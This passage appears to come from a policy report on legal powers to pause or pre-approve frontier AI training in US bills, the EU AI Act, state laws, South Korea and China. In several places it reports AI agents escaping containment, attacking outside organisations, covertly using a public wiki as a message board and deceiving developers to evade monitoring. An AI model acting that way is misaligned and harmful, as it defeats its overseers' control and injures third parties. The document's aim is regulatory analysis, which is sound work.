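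The provisional measures in Anthropic's June framework would address much of both arguments. An official could halt training at once, and the order would lapse unless a judge upheld it within, say, ten days. The government would still have to prove its case, but training would stay paused in the meantime. The framework mentioned these measures only as an option and did not apply them to training, but Congress could extend them to cover it.

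### The company's interest

Anthropic would benefit from the design of its draft, given the June order and its dispute with the Pentagon. thezvi concluded that the company feared government enforcement against itself more than it worried about the government's ability to enforce rules against everyone. The draft would also spare it from complying with several state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

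Its fear of abuse is reasonable despite this self-interest, especially after the August ruling, but the self-interest makes the weaker parts of the draft harder to excuse. Independent evaluators would certify themselves instead of obtaining a licence, and developers could choose and pay them. Bullock expects them to compete by offering the least bothersome checks at the lowest price. Commerce would rely on these evaluators for much of what it knew about a company's activities, so a lenient evaluator could leave it with no case to bring.

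The draft may also protect Anthropic less than it seems to. Cimino says it would not replace export controls or the government's other national-security powers. Commerce could therefore send another letter like the one in June instead of proving an imminent catastrophe to a judge. Officials would have a stronger incentive to do so than under the FRONTIER Act, because the alternative to a letter would be harder.

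In his reply to critics, Cimino said the damage threshold came from California law and would not remove companies' liability for smaller harms, though he accepted that it was probably time to reconsider the threshold. He agreed that the bar for blocking a model could not be "so high that the power never gets used". He also pointed out that the draft would require developers to report when a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems, a requirement that would have covered the Hugging Face break-in.

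According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic has promised to revise the part of the bill on state laws, whose wording it called "not precise enough". Cimino said the new version would make clearer that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. He added that Anthropic would spend the coming months exploring how the government could adjust the pace of frontier development across the industry. Officials could apply such a power directly to training, without first showing that a particular model was about to cause a catastrophe.

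## Bills in Congress for prior approval, a pause or a ban

The emergency bills let a developer train until an official or a judge finds a reason to stop it. Prior approval would require the developer to justify training before it starts. Since 2025, members of Congress have proposed measures that partly or fully adopt this approach, from compulsory tests before release to a ban on certain kinds of AI. Only the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would clearly require permission to train.

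### How the burden shifts

If officials examine a model and cannot tell whether it is dangerous, the burden of proof determines whether the developer can continue. It can continue if officials need proof of danger to issue a stop order, but it must wait if it needs their approval and has to show that the model is safe.

A law can also shift only part of the burden to the developer. It might require the developer to hand over its test results, but let it go ahead if officials don't object within 30 days, even if they haven't finished reviewing the results.

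At $2.50 an hour for each chip, 100,000 Nvidia H100s cost $6 million a day, so a 45-day review before a training run would cost $270 million if the chips stood idle. The developer could usually use some of them for other work, but would also lose revenue by releasing the model later. If the review cost $270 million in all, it would pay for itself if it had at least a 27% chance of preventing a disaster that would do $1 billion of damage, or at least a 0.27% chance of preventing one that would do $100 billion. People who disagree about prior approval often do so because they disagree about how bad the worst outcome could be.

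### Testing before release

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, S. 2938, would make developers submit their most powerful models to the Energy Department for testing. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced it in the US Senate in September 2025. Legisletter's summary lists one cosponsor from each party and no action since the bill was referred to committee. The bill covers systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Energy Secretary could change that definition only with Congress's approval, according to Congress Docket.

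The department would have 90 days to set up a testing programme with classified tests and attempts to jailbreak the models. Developers would have to take part and provide whatever the department requested, including code, weights and training data. Nobody could deploy a covered system without meeting these duties, and violations would carry a fine of at least $1 million a day. That minimum is about 7% of average daily revenue for a company that takes in $5 billion a year.

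After testing a model, the department would send the developer a report on the risks, but a developer that had cooperated could release the model even if the report was alarming. The bill sets no deadline for the tests and does not make clear what a developer must do to count as participating. If enrolling and supplying the materials is enough, slow testing would not delay a release, but if the tests must be complete, the department could hold a model back indefinitely without refusing it.

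A related drafting problem is that the ban on deployment does not start and end with the programme, which expires seven years after enactment. Developers cannot take part in the programme before it exists or after it expires, so the ban, read literally, would apply to every covered system during those periods. A court would probably avoid that result, and Congress could rule it out with one sentence.

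The bill leaves training and internal use lawful because it defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody. A company that takes steps to start a training run counts as a developer, so the department could probably demand weights and data during the run, but it could not order the run to stop.

The bill may matter more for the rules it could lead to. Within 360 days of enactment, the Energy Secretary would have to recommend a permanent oversight system to Congress, including licensing requirements and ways to monitor chips and cloud computing. The programme would also have to develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, up to nationalisation. A much longer draft AI bill from Sen. Blackburn's office contains a title with the same main headings as Hawley's bill.

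Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, S. 5061, in the US Senate on 21 July. The bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency a model's weights at least 21 days before putting the model on the market, or face a fine of at least $100,000 for each day it remained available, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*. The text from Sen. Warner's office (2026) defines a frontier model by its ability, or potential ability after modification, to perform tasks that pose a serious risk. This definition could cover a dangerous small model that a compute threshold would miss, but a developer could not be sure before training whether its model would qualify.

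Senate Democrats also sought 45 days of access before release, under a bill to create an AI Safety Board. Opponents blocked the bill in September 2026. Warner's waiting period would last 21 days, and the voluntary framework under the June executive order gives the government up to 30. Such access lets officials find a problem and warn the developer, but once the period ends they need some other power to keep the model off the market.

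In September, Senate negotiators were discussing a draft bill that would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe. Companies could challenge the decision in federal court. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarised a Reuters report on the talks between John Thune (the Republican majority leader), Ted Cruz (the Commerce Committee's chair) and Amy Klobuchar (a senior Democrat). Developers would also have a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. That duty could influence how they train a model, but the reported blocking power applies only to release.

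The negotiators had not published a text or settled how much power the government would have, and they disagreed about who should run the safety tests. A shortage of testing staff would favour the developer if the government had to test a model before blocking it, but would keep the model off the market if it had to pass a test before release.

### A freeze on data centres

The US Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), S. 4214, would pause the building and upgrading of AI data centres. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, introduced it in March. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, published by Sanders's office, the sponsors called it "a reasonable pause to the development of AI". Developers could continue training models in existing data centres, but they might find it hard to expand because replacing old chips with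 faster ones could count as an upgrade.

The moratorium would begin on enactment, and no agency could lift it. It would last until Congress passed one or more laws requiring federal approval of AI products before release, sharing the economic gains with workers, and limiting data centres' effects on electricity bills, the climate and local communities. One of those laws would also have to end the moratorium expressly. However, a later Congress could repeal the moratorium without meeting any of these conditions, because one Congress cannot bind the next.

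The Energy Secretary could inspect sites and issue subpoenas, but only to check compliance and gather information. The bill only instructs future legislators to create the approval system, and does not say which agency would approve products, how long it would have to decide or what would happen if it missed a deadline.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in late September 2026, as S. 5493 and H.R. 10538. It would ban some systems permanently, pause the development of others, and then require permission to build and release advanced models.

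The sponsors changed their definition of superintelligence before they introduced the bill. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the planned bill from Sen. Sanders's office, included AI that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which might already have described models on the market. By 23 September, the definition required AI to exceed human performance across most domains, according to the press release reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Both versions also covered AI capable of disempowering humanity.

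The bill's ban on "precursor" systems has more immediate consequences. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that the text defines a precursor characteristic as one that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of them, and internal use would count as deployment. One is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and another concerns hacking. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds the capacities to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify the system's own functions. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* reports that the sponsors also wanted to prohibit the ability to subvert shutdown commands.

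Reason objects that this would outlaw models already in use. The sponsors said in their press release that current AI can hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI. The objection is convincing given the bill's wording. OpenAI had found in August that Astra might have reached the company's Critical level for hacking, and almost any chatbot can deceive someone if a user asks it to. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he praised the technology's potential for medicine. To protect medical uses, the bill would need to say how strong a trait must be before it makes a system illegal.

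The House version would temporarily pause development of AI systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The new department's secretary would adjust this threshold each year. During the pause, developers could not train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one they had not yet released. This could stop a developer from retraining a released model to fix a safety flaw, unless the law made an exception for repairs.

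The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had established the required safety rules. Both conditions concern the department's readiness, so the pause could end without a finding that any model was safe. A president could prolong the pause by filling posts slowly, or shorten it by filling them quickly and accepting weak rules. Congress could also prolong it by withholding money for staff. Since government departments nearly always have vacancies, "fully staffed" would need a precise definition.

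After the pause, developers would have to file plans with the department before starting work and get its approval before public deployment. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that they would also need authorisation to develop advanced models. The department could order a dangerous system disconnected from the internet, modified or disabled. The sponsors want the department to monitor models at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. Supervised removal would work only if the law let a developer keep a prohibited model while repairing it.

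People who recklessly broke certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison. Others could receive a ten-year ban from the industry. A legal action that the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty" could force a company to dissolve.

Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, which he thinks might attract some Republicans. Reason notes that the September bill uses this term only once and never defines it. A narrower bill would have to specify how much of the research AI may do. In November, the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI used in research. A ban that applied only when AI worked without human help would allow this use of AI, but a ban on "greatly" accelerating research might not.

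For a developer that wants to train a new model above every compute threshold and then release it, the proposals would have these effects:

| Proposal | Could it start training? | Could it release the model if officials never answered? |
|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 (Hawley) | Yes, though officials could probably demand data | Probably, if it had enrolled and supplied the materials |
| S. 5061 (Warner) | Yes | Yes, after 21 days |
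| AI Safety Board bill | Yes, because the access period precedes release, not training | The access period would end after 45 days |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Yes, on the reported terms | Yes, unless the government blocked it |
| S. 4214 (Sanders) | Yes, in an existing data centre | Yes, until Congress passed an approval law |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Not during the pause, and afterwards only with authorisation | No, unless the department's rules treated silence as approval |

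### Constitutional and administrative limits

Under the First Amendment, US courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which stop speech before it happens. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a film censor had to approve a film or go to court within a short, fixed period, and had to bear the burden of proof. The court then had to decide promptly. If these rules applied to AI models, a system that treated a regulator's silence as refusal would be highly vulnerable to a constitutional challenge.

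Whether First Amendment limits on prior restraint apply depends partly on what the government restricts. In *Bernstein v. US Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that export licensing for encryption source code was an unlawful prior restraint, because programmers use code to express ideas. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, so the opinion is not binding precedent. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, reasoning that the law targeted what the program did rather than what it expressed.

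Model weights seem closer to the DVD program, since they are billions of numbers that hardly anyone reads for ideas. Training a model in a private data centre is even less like publishing. A developer could reply that training is a necessary step in producing text, and cite the Supreme Court's 1983 decision in *Minneapolis Star*, which struck down a special tax on newspapers' paper and ink. The government's position would be strongest if it based its decisions on computing power or measured hacking ability, and weakest if officials could reject a model because of the opinions in its answers. The approval law that S. 4214 calls for would have to ensure, among other things, that products do not threaten "the future of humanity". Congress would need to turn that into much narrower criteria.

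In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that agencies need clear authorisation from Congress to use powers of great economic and political significance. In *Loper Bright* (2024), it told judges to interpret statutes for themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reading. Assembling a licensing system from older laws is therefore risky, and a new statute that names the official in charge, the activity covered and the grounds for refusal would be safer.

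A developer can already ask a court to end an agency's unreasonable delay. But the court will usually order the agency to decide without telling it what to decide, and the lawsuit may last longer than the training run. A fixed deadline would help more. If a missed deadline counted as refusal, the developer could go to court the next day. If it counted as approval, the developer could start work, but an overwhelmed agency might let a dangerous model through.

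The penalties in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act could also be challenged as too vague. Courts can strike down a criminal law that doesn't make clear what it forbids, and an engineer may not know before a training run whether the model will develop a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. The penalties would be easier to defend in court if the Act made it a crime to continue training after a specified test result or an official warning.

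Equal protection, which requires the government to treat similar cases alike unless it has a good reason not to, is easier to satisfy. Courts usually uphold an economic distinction if it has any rational basis, so a compute threshold would probably survive even though it misses some dangerous small models. The greater risk is that an official approves one company's model and rejects a similar one from a company the president dislikes. In August, a judge found that the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. Such retaliation also violates the right to free speech. Published criteria and written reasons would make this favouritism easier to expose.

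S. 2938 largely avoids these limits by requiring tests instead of permission. The Senate negotiators would let a company challenge a decision in court. Anthropic's draft emergency bill comes closest to the *Freedman* rules, because the government would have to persuade a judge before it could stop a model. A prior-approval law could not easily do the same, because it is meant to make the developer prove its case first.

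### The case for asking first

The developer has the best evidence about its model, so it makes sense for the developer to produce that evidence. Under an emergency law, officials may not see it in time, as happened with the Hugging Face break-in. A developer that needs prior approval cannot proceed if it hides its results or has not run the tests.

Prior approval could also ease the pressure to race, because no company could get ahead by skipping a review that all of them must pass. Casar said that letting firms rely on voluntary commitments, based on their own tolerance for risk, "is not how this works in any other industry". Drug companies, for example, need permission before they test a new medicine on people. Some employees of AI companies agree. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, supported the bill and said "we shouldn't be playing such games", according to the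 Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

These arguments are strongest just before a developer publishes a model's weights, because the finished model can be tested and no later order can recall the weights. They are weaker at the start of pre-training, when officials would be judging a plan, the developer's safeguards and the behaviour of earlier models. That review could reveal poor security or an inadequate way of stopping the run, but not what the new model would be able to do.

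### Delay, capture and foreign competition

Officials who approve a model that later causes a disaster will face public blame, while hardly anyone will notice the benefits lost when they delay a safe one. They therefore have reason to keep asking for more evidence. A developer might need approval several times for one model, because training proceeds in stages and continues after release. If each change required a new 45-day review, the reviews for eight changes would take about a year. Reviewers could avoid this by approving a range of changes in advance, but they would then know less about each one.

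A licensing agency may also come to serve the industry it regulates, a problem economists call regulatory capture. The officials best able to judge frontier training will often have worked for one of a few companies, and may hope to do so again. Those companies can afford large teams to prepare applications, but a new competitor may not. High compute thresholds exempt most small firms, but not a newcomer that wants to train a frontier model.

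Political control is a danger even if the agency resists the industry. Blaze Media's *Bern notice* accepts that advanced AI could pose serious threats, but warns that a cabinet department that decides which systems may proceed would become politicised. The dispute between the Trump administration and Anthropic makes this worry more than theoretical. Under prior approval, a hostile official could block a developer simply by leaving its application unanswered. A deadline, an independent board and early court review would reduce the risk, but with some loss of speed or expertise.

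Opponents also argue that American restrictions would help China. Chinese developers already offer capable models with downloadable weights. An American approval law would not stop foreign companies from training such models, and users in the United States could still download them.

Sanders answers that the two countries will have to cooperate, as the United States and the Soviet Union did on nuclear arms. His September bill would direct the government to seek international agreements against superintelligence. His data-centre bill would prohibit exports of AI chips to countries without comparable laws, which at first would be nearly all countries. The export ban would slow some foreign projects, but it would also penalise allies and encourage other countries to make their own chips.

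The China argument has much less force against a short review before release than against a long pause. A 45-day review would shorten an American developer's lead over foreign competitors by at most 45 days, if nothing else changes. The pause in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act could last for years, because the government would first have to build a new department, and the bill does not make the pause conditional on China also stopping. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement.

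## Laws in force in the European Union, California and New York

The European Union, California, New York, Illinois and South Korea have passed laws on frontier AI while Congress debates its bills, but none of these laws expressly lets an official halt a training run. The EU's AI Act comes closest, because it lets the European Commission require a developer to reduce a model's risks and does not specify how. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that dealt directly with shutting down training, but the governor vetoed it.

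### The Commission's powers under the AI Act

The AI Act applies to companies that put general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they train them. Their duties began in August 2025, but the Commission's AI Office could only ask for cooperation until 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to enforce those duties.

Article 52 requires developers to notify the Commission within two weeks about a model that has reached or will reach 10^25 operations. It sets no deadline for the Commission to answer a developer that argues its model poses no systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU. A slow reply therefore delays a possible exemption but does not affect the training run.

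Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three powers that the Commission can use in sequence:

- **Information.** Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and other information from a developer.
- **Evaluation.** Under Article 92, it can test a model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that may include source code. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.
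- **Measures.** Under Article 93, it can "request" that a developer meet its basic duties, mitigate a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

Ignoring such a request can lead to a fine under Article 101 of up to 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $20 billion in revenue could be fined $600 million, roughly the cost of leaving 100,000 H100 chips idle for 100 days at the rental price used earlier.

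Under Article 90, a panel of independent scientists can send the AI Office a "qualified alert", with its reasons, if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. At least a simple majority of the members must agree, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*, an online copy of the panel's rules. The Commission may then investigate but does not have to, and the panel cannot restrict a model itself.

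As worded, Article 93 makes it easier for the Commission to take a model off the European market than to make the developer fix it. Before requesting mitigation, the Commission needs an evaluation that has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk. To restrict, withdraw or recall a model, it needs only to find the measure "necessary and appropriate". In practice, EU law's general requirement of proportionality would lead it to try the milder measure first.

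Articles 92 and 93 set no deadline for the Commission, so the developer can continue if the Commission does not act. The act also applies procedural rights from EU product-safety law, according to a recital reproduced by Springlex. A company normally gets at least ten working days to respond before a measure takes effect, though officials can shorten this in an emergency. In the two weeks that ten working days span, the 100,000 chips in the earlier example could perform about 6 × 10^25 operations, six times the EU threshold.

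A developer normally has two months to ask the EU's General Court to annul a Commission decision. The decision stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it. If the decision imposes a fine, the court can also reduce or increase it.

Only the Commission can enforce the act's rules on general-purpose models, but other officials can act under other laws. In August 2024, Ireland's Data Protection Commission went to court to stop X from using Europeans' posts to train its Grok models, and X agreed to suspend the practice. The regulator's power under privacy law covered only the data, so X could keep training Grok on other text. Even so, this is a rare case of a public authority interrupting part of a frontier developer's training.

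### Could mitigation include a pause in training?

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to mitigate risks from a model's development, sale and use. The act does not define mitigation measures, so a pause in training could arguably count as one. *Generally Speaking* (2025), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, notes that the Commission considers developers' duties to apply from the start of the large pre-training run. If a danger arises during training that the developer cannot otherwise contain, stopping may be the only mitigation available.

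The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which developers can follow to show that they comply with the act, similarly treats evaluation as integral to a model's whole life cycle. Its signatories promise to decide whether to proceed with development based on whether the risks are acceptable. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, so they could hardly argue that halting development has nothing to do with managing risk, but they could argue that the code leaves the decision to them.

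The argument against reading Article 93 to include a pause in training starts from its list of measures. The most drastic ones, "restrict", "withdraw" and "recall", all concern the market, and legislators could easily have added "suspend training". A halt would also seriously interfere with a private business, and EU courts expect a clear legal basis for that.

The act's research exemption is a further obstacle. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out that the definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before release. A first training run looks very much like development before release.

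This exemption is hard to reconcile with a duty to mitigate risks from development. The most natural reading is that a developer becomes answerable for how it develops a model once it has put that model on the market. On that reading, the Commission could probably require a pause in further reinforcement learning on a model already sold in Europe if an evaluation showed that this training was causing the danger. It probably could not stop the first pre-training run of a successor.

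A narrow measure would be easier to defend than a general halt. For example, the Commission might tell a developer to stop reinforcement learning on systems that can reach the internet until the developer had repaired its containment.

The Commission also has a safer way to obtain a pause. Before requesting a measure, it may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers to mitigate a systemic risk, Article 93(3) lets the Commission make the offer binding. A developer that offered to suspend a run would be treating the pause as mitigation, so the Commission would probably not have to prove in court that it was. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, under which companies often settle investigations by promising to change their behaviour.

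Such an offer might not be entirely voluntary. A developer that fears losing the European market has good reason to give up a few weeks of training, just as Anthropic had good reason to accept the Commerce Department's terms in June. The European procedure would at least produce a formal decision, which the June negotiations did not.

### Escaped models and the first investigations

The research exemption became a practical problem after the Hugging Face break-in. Andrš (2026) notes in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the model with the broadest confirmed role was one OpenAI used only internally. She argues that a company cannot assume the act exempts such models.

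One basis for this view is Recital 97, part of the act's explanatory preamble. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a model counts as being on the market if its developer builds it into a system and sells that system or puts it into service. The exception for purely internal processes does not cover models with systemic risk. A frontier model that runs a company's internal coding tool might therefore count as being on the market before any customer has used it. The company could still object that it uses the tool only in California, because the act defines putting a system into service by its use in the EU.

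*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum for the research group Apollo Research, examines four readings under which the act would cover internal use and tests them against the research exemptions. Even if one of these readings is right, it helps the Commission only once the company is using the model, and during a first training run there is usually nothing to use yet.

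A Commission official told Euronews that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the act would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, this broad reading is likely to lead to legal disputes. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers have already argued that the exemption puts testing outside the act's scope.

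If the official is right, the Commission gains its power when an escape happens, which would be too late to prevent the first incident but could help prevent a second. It would also give developers an awkward incentive to detect fewer escapes, since that would keep them outside the act for longer.

The AI Office's first formal step was to send two sets of requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. One set covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models on the market. The other, sent to more than 30 companies, covered copyright and training data.

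Asked by a journalist about OpenAI's agents on 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). He did not mention training. A few days earlier, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. The company had filed an incident report, but Regnier would not say when. The timing matters because Article 55 requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about this one for weeks.

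In October the office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Anthropic received one because Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three outside organisations. Constantin writes that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the office found the documents insufficient.

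The Commission asked more questions on 6 November. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press and that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

The act's reporting duty may not fill this gap in the Commission's knowledge. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable under the act but that future incidents may not be.

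So far the Commission has only asked for information. By early December it was planning formal proceedings against both companies, possibly before the end of the month, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. People familiar with the plans said the escapes might count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the Commission pursues that theory and the courts accept it, the Commission will have a much better argument for requiring changes to training.

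The European Commission may not move quickly. It calls informal compliance dialogues its "first tool of choice". Christoph describes the unit that oversees the most capable models as small, and cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain for at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that Pour Demain and others urged EU leaders in November to use every step from evaluations to fines and removal from the market.

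The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments, took effect on 27 July 2026, as Mondaq's *Neural Network* (2026) reports. It postponed duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as in hiring, but did not change the wording of Articles 92 and 93. It also put the AI Office, which was already stretched, in charge of AI products made by the same developer as the underlying model.

### California's vetoed shutdown duty

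SB 1047, a bill by California state senator Scott Wiener, addressed training more directly than the AI Act does. Before starting to train a covered model, a developer would have needed the ability to promptly carry out a "full shutdown", which the bill defined as stopping the model's training as well as every copy and modified version under the developer's control. The developer would also have had to write down in advance when it would do so, and to consider whether a sudden stop might disrupt critical infrastructure.

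The duty extended to companies that rent out large computing clusters. They would have had to be able to shut down the resources a customer was using to train or run a model.

No official could have ordered a shutdown under the bill. The state attorney general could have sued a developer for breaking its duties and asked a judge for an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something. If a company had begun training without a working shutdown mechanism, a judge could have ordered it to stop until it had one. Earlier versions expressly mentioned orders to shut down or delete a model, but the final version referred only to injunctions in general.

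The trigger would therefore have been a breach of the law. A developer that took every required step could have continued an alarming training run, unless the attorney general persuaded the court that its precautions were inadequate. This power is narrower than the one the FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Secretary, but it is easier to use early, because a missing safeguard is easier to prove than an imminent catastrophe.

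Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting. On 29 September 2025 he signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which replaced most of the earlier bill's safety requirements with duties to publish and report.

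New York's legislature passed a strict version of the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amend it, and the amendments followed in March 2026.

| | SB 1047, vetoed | SB 53, in force since January 2026 | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main developers covered | Those training a model with over 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing | Those with a model above 10^26 operations and over $500 million in revenue | Those that had spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Much the same as SB 53 |
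| Ability to shut down training | Required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Release at an unreasonable risk of mass harm | Banned | No ban | Banned | No ban |
| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum civil penalty | 10% of the cost of the model's training computation, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

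### What SB 53 can still do about training

The attorney general could seek a penalty if a large developer broke a promise in its published safety framework to pause training in certain conditions. However, 100,000 H100 chips cost $6 million a day, or $1 million every four hours. A developer could treat a single penalty as a small extra expense, although a long breach might count as several violations. It could also leave the promise out of its framework, as OpenAI did.

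The statute doesn't authorize the attorney general to seek an injunction against a dangerous training run. California's general law on unfair competition allows injunctions against unlawful business practices, and the attorney general might try to use it against a developer that ignored its own framework. A judge would then have to decide whether the AI statute, which relies mainly on disclosure and fines, allows such an order.

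Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The office can pass on what it learns, but it cannot order a developer to stop. It may also learn little about incidents during training, because a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. Nobody was reported hurt in the Hugging Face break-in. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

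### New York and Illinois

As first passed, the RAISE Act gave New York's attorney general a stronger power, which was to ask a court for an injunction against deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people. Deployment included the developer's own use of the model, so a court could have stopped internal use. But the definition expressly excluded use that was reasonably necessary to train, develop or evaluate a model, so the power did not cover training.

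The amended act contains no ban on dangerous deployment that a court could enforce. It creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to receive developers' reports and oversee their disclosures. The office could become a well-informed regulator, and it would receive reports much sooner under the act's 72-hour deadline than under California's 15-day one. But the office has no power to suspend training or withdraw a model. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

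Illinois's SB 315 follows the same model and adds independent audits of large developers. An auditor might discover that a company was ignoring its own safety rules during training, which a state could easily miss if it relied on the company's reports. The law does not authorize anyone to stop the run because of the auditor's findings. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, unless Congress overrides it and similar state laws first.

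### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, includes a power that appears stronger. Article 40 lets the science minister investigate a company and order it to stop or correct a violation. Article 32 requires companies to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the life of any system trained with at least 10^26 operations. The minister could argue that a company breaks this duty by continuing a training run without assessing its dangers, and that only halting the run would end the violation.

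The company could answer that the violation is the missing assessment, and that it can correct this while training continues. This is probably right, because the act does not make training unlawful. The act's threshold, like the FRONTIER Act's, is based on computation already used, so it might not cover a first run until late in training. The maximum fine for disobeying an order is 30 million won, or about $20,000, which would pay for roughly five minutes of the 100,000-chip run. The government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

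China requires official checks before some AI services reach the public. Article 17 of its 2023 *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* requires providers whose services could influence public opinion or mobilise people to complete a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities. In practice, companies wait for the filing to go through before they launch. Article 2 exempts organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so the measures do not restrict training a model that stays inside the company.

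Officials can suspend a service if its provider refuses to correct a violation. Article 14 requires the provider to stop generating illegal output and to correct the model by means such as further training. An enforcement action could thus lead to more training.

China's 2023 research-ethics rules come closer to requiring prior approval. An ethics committee must approve certain research before it begins, and projects to develop algorithmic models that can mobilise the public or guide opinion also need a second review by outside experts. The committee can later suspend or end a project it has approved. But the institution doing the research normally appoints the committee, so a developer's own appointees could make the first decision about its training run.

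## Drug trials and virus research: powers to stop research

Current AI laws give officials little power over training, but the US government has been stopping other kinds of research for decades. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can block a drug trial before it starts or suspend it later, whoever funds it. Federal officials have relied mainly on withholding federal funding to control experiments that could make viruses more dangerous.

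### How a drug trial starts

Before 1962, an American company could test a new drug on people without telling the FDA. Congress changed this after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States. The trial's sponsor, usually a drug company, must now file an investigational new drug application. eCFR's *Investigational New Drug Application*, the current text of the federal rules, sets out the procedure:

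1. The sponsor sends the FDA its plan for the trial, the results of animal tests and details of how it makes the drug.
2. The FDA has 30 days to review the application. Nobody may receive the drug during this time unless the FDA clears the trial early.
3. If the FDA has not imposed a *clinical hold* by the end of the 30 days, the trial may begin. The sponsor does not need a letter of approval.
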